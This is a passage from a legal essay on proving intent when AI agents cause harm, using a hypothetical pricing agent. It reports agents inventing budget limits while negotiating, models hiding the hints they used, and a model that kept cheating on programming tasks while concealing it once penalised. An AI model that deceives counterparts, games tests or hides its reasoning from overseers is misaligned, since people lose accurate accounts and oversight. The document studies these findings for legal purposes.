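The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the test setup removed software it needed or corrupted its files. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement, but they invented budget limits and costs without having been told to mislead anyone.

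Persistence is weaker evidence of purpose than Gervais and Nay suggest. An agent that keeps trying to build the server it was told to build is following instructions, and persistence by Nora's agent would show only that it was pursuing profit, which nobody doubts. The negotiations are more relevant to Nora because they show agents choosing a questionable method that nobody specified. The experiments need repeating, because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran them and did the first evaluation with little human direction.

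### Doing without purpose

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that requiring proof of intention could let their users escape liability. They propose two rules instead. Where a legal rule requires intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

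Ayres and Balkin's main argument is based on why the law considers people's state of mind. American law makes it hard for politicians to sue over false statements because newspapers that feared punishment for honest mistakes would print less. A program has no such fear, so they see no freedom to protect. They also say that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Human intentions still matter in their view. A person who prompts a model to produce damaging claims about a public figure, regardless of whether they are true, would have the state of mind that defamation law requires.

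In Nora's case, a court would presume that the agent intended the rival's return if that was foreseeable, and then ask whether Nora and the developer had taken reasonable care. But Nora, unlike her agent, can be frightened by the risk of liability. If she had made the same price cuts by hand, the claimant would have had to prove an anticompetitive purpose, but because she used an agent, carelessness is enough. Ayres and Balkin set out to stop people from gaining an advantage by using AI, but here their rule would put Nora at a disadvantage for using it. That might be justified if agents retaliate more reliably than shopkeepers do, which a legislature could investigate. The presumption about foreseeable consequences resembles the short-lived English rule in *DPP v Smith*.

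Gervais and Nay criticise the view that AI can't have intentions as "metaphysical denial" and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. But both sides would ascribe intentions to a program when it is useful, and both would hold people liable, so they are closer than the criticism suggests. They disagree mostly about whether an agent's behaviour is worth studying as a sign of purpose or only as a source of risk.

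Yavar Bathaee's earlier paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), is more pessimistic. It argues that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions or predict what it will do, a court cannot infer its owner's intent from those decisions, and the owner can plausibly say that the harm was unforeseeable. Ashton explains that Bathaee worried about two kinds of intent requirement. "Basis" intent is part of what makes conduct unlawful, as in spoofing. "Gatekeeper" intent is what a claimant must show before a court will consider the claim. Ashton's example of gatekeeper intent is *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect does not make a law unconstitutional without a discriminatory purpose.

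Bathaee proposed a sliding scale in which courts would keep the usual tests of intent and causation when a system is transparent or people supervise it, and relax them when an opaque system runs by itself. This would give owners a reason to supervise their systems, but also a reason to pretend to, for example by having an employee approve 300 price changes in a morning without checking them.

His argument about intent is stronger than his argument about causation. An expert who can't read a model's internal calculations can force a price cut and record the response, or rerun the agent without one line of its instructions. Such tests can show what caused the agent to retaliate, but not what Nora wanted.

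The proposals would treat Nora's case as follows:

| Proposal | Likely finding | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ashton's definitions | The agent intended both the rival's return and the higher prices its customers paid | The agent |
| Causal test | The agent intended the rival's return but not the customers' loss | The agent |
| Operational agency | Little evidence of purpose, but possibly carelessness or recklessness | The developer and Nora |
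| Functional Intentionality Test | Level 2 or 3, with no finding about any outcome | The agent |
| Objective standards | Liability if people failed to take reasonable care | The developer and Nora |
| Sliding scale | A relaxed test of intent, because nobody supervised the agent | Mainly Nora |

### Prompts, logs and written reasoning

A claimant who has to prove Nora's own purpose should start with her prompt, because she wrote it. "Maximise long-run profit" proves little, but "teach them that discounting doesn't pay" would be close to an admission that she wanted to deter price cuts. Developers often also give agents hidden instructions. An instruction never to let a competitor undercut the client twice would be evidence of the developer's aims, but Nora might never have seen it.

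Logs are better evidence of what happened than of why. They can show that the agent read the rival's price at 9:02, cut Nora's price at 9:03 and lost money all week. They may also show that Nora opened the weekly report in which the agent described its price war, which would be good evidence that she knew about it from then on.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, for example "cut to $40 so that they go back up". Courts have always lacked a record of the decision-maker's thoughts, but research on language models gives several reasons to be careful about treating this written reasoning as one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that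 didn't mention the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers put hints in questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Training can make a model's written reasoning even less reliable. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

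Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. The research group METR found in 2025 that models seldom used a hint without mentioning it when the hint was complicated enough that they had to work through it in writing. Planning a price war that depends on predicting a rival's moves over several weeks may be more like working through a complicated hint than answering a multiple-choice question.

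An incriminating note is therefore stronger evidence than a clean record. If Nora's agent wrote that it was cutting the price to bring the rival back, and then lost money until the rival returned, the note and the conduct support each other. If it wrote that it was clearing old stock, a court should check whether there was old stock to clear. An expert could also delete the sentence about the rival from the agent's notes and test whether a copy of the agent still cuts the price. This test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by trial, so a claimant should ask early that the developer preserve it.

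Even perfectly accurate reasoning by the agent is evidence about Nora only if something connects her to it, such as her having read it.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

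AB 316 prevents Nora from arguing that she is not responsible because the agent acted by itself. But if the claim requires an anticompetitive purpose, she can still argue that she had none. The claimant has to prove her purpose, so denying it is not a defence based on autonomy. She can also argue that she could not have foreseen the retaliation, using much of the same evidence about how independently the agent behaved, and she can blame the developer. AB 316 will probably matter more in negligence cases, where it stops the developer and the user from both blaming the program. It does not specify whose state of mind counts.

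Connecticut's SB 5 has a similar rule for employers that rely on automated tools. A rejected applicant must still prove disparate treatment or disparate impact, and the law would not have supplied the evidence missing from Mobley's intent claim against Workday.

The Law Commission of England and Wales reviewed these problems in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that made no recommendations. It was concerned that autonomous systems could cause harm for which no person is liable, partly because many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which it called radical, but doubted that current systems are advanced enough to justify it.

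If AI agents had legal personality, courts could apply the tests of purpose to them directly, because an agent could be a defendant with its own intent. But Mukherjee and Chang warn that developers and users could use such a defendant to avoid liability. For example, if a court found that Nora's agent had intended the overcharge, her customers would have to collect the money from an agent with no bank account. Gervais and Nay think that the existing rules for attributing conduct to people are already sufficient.
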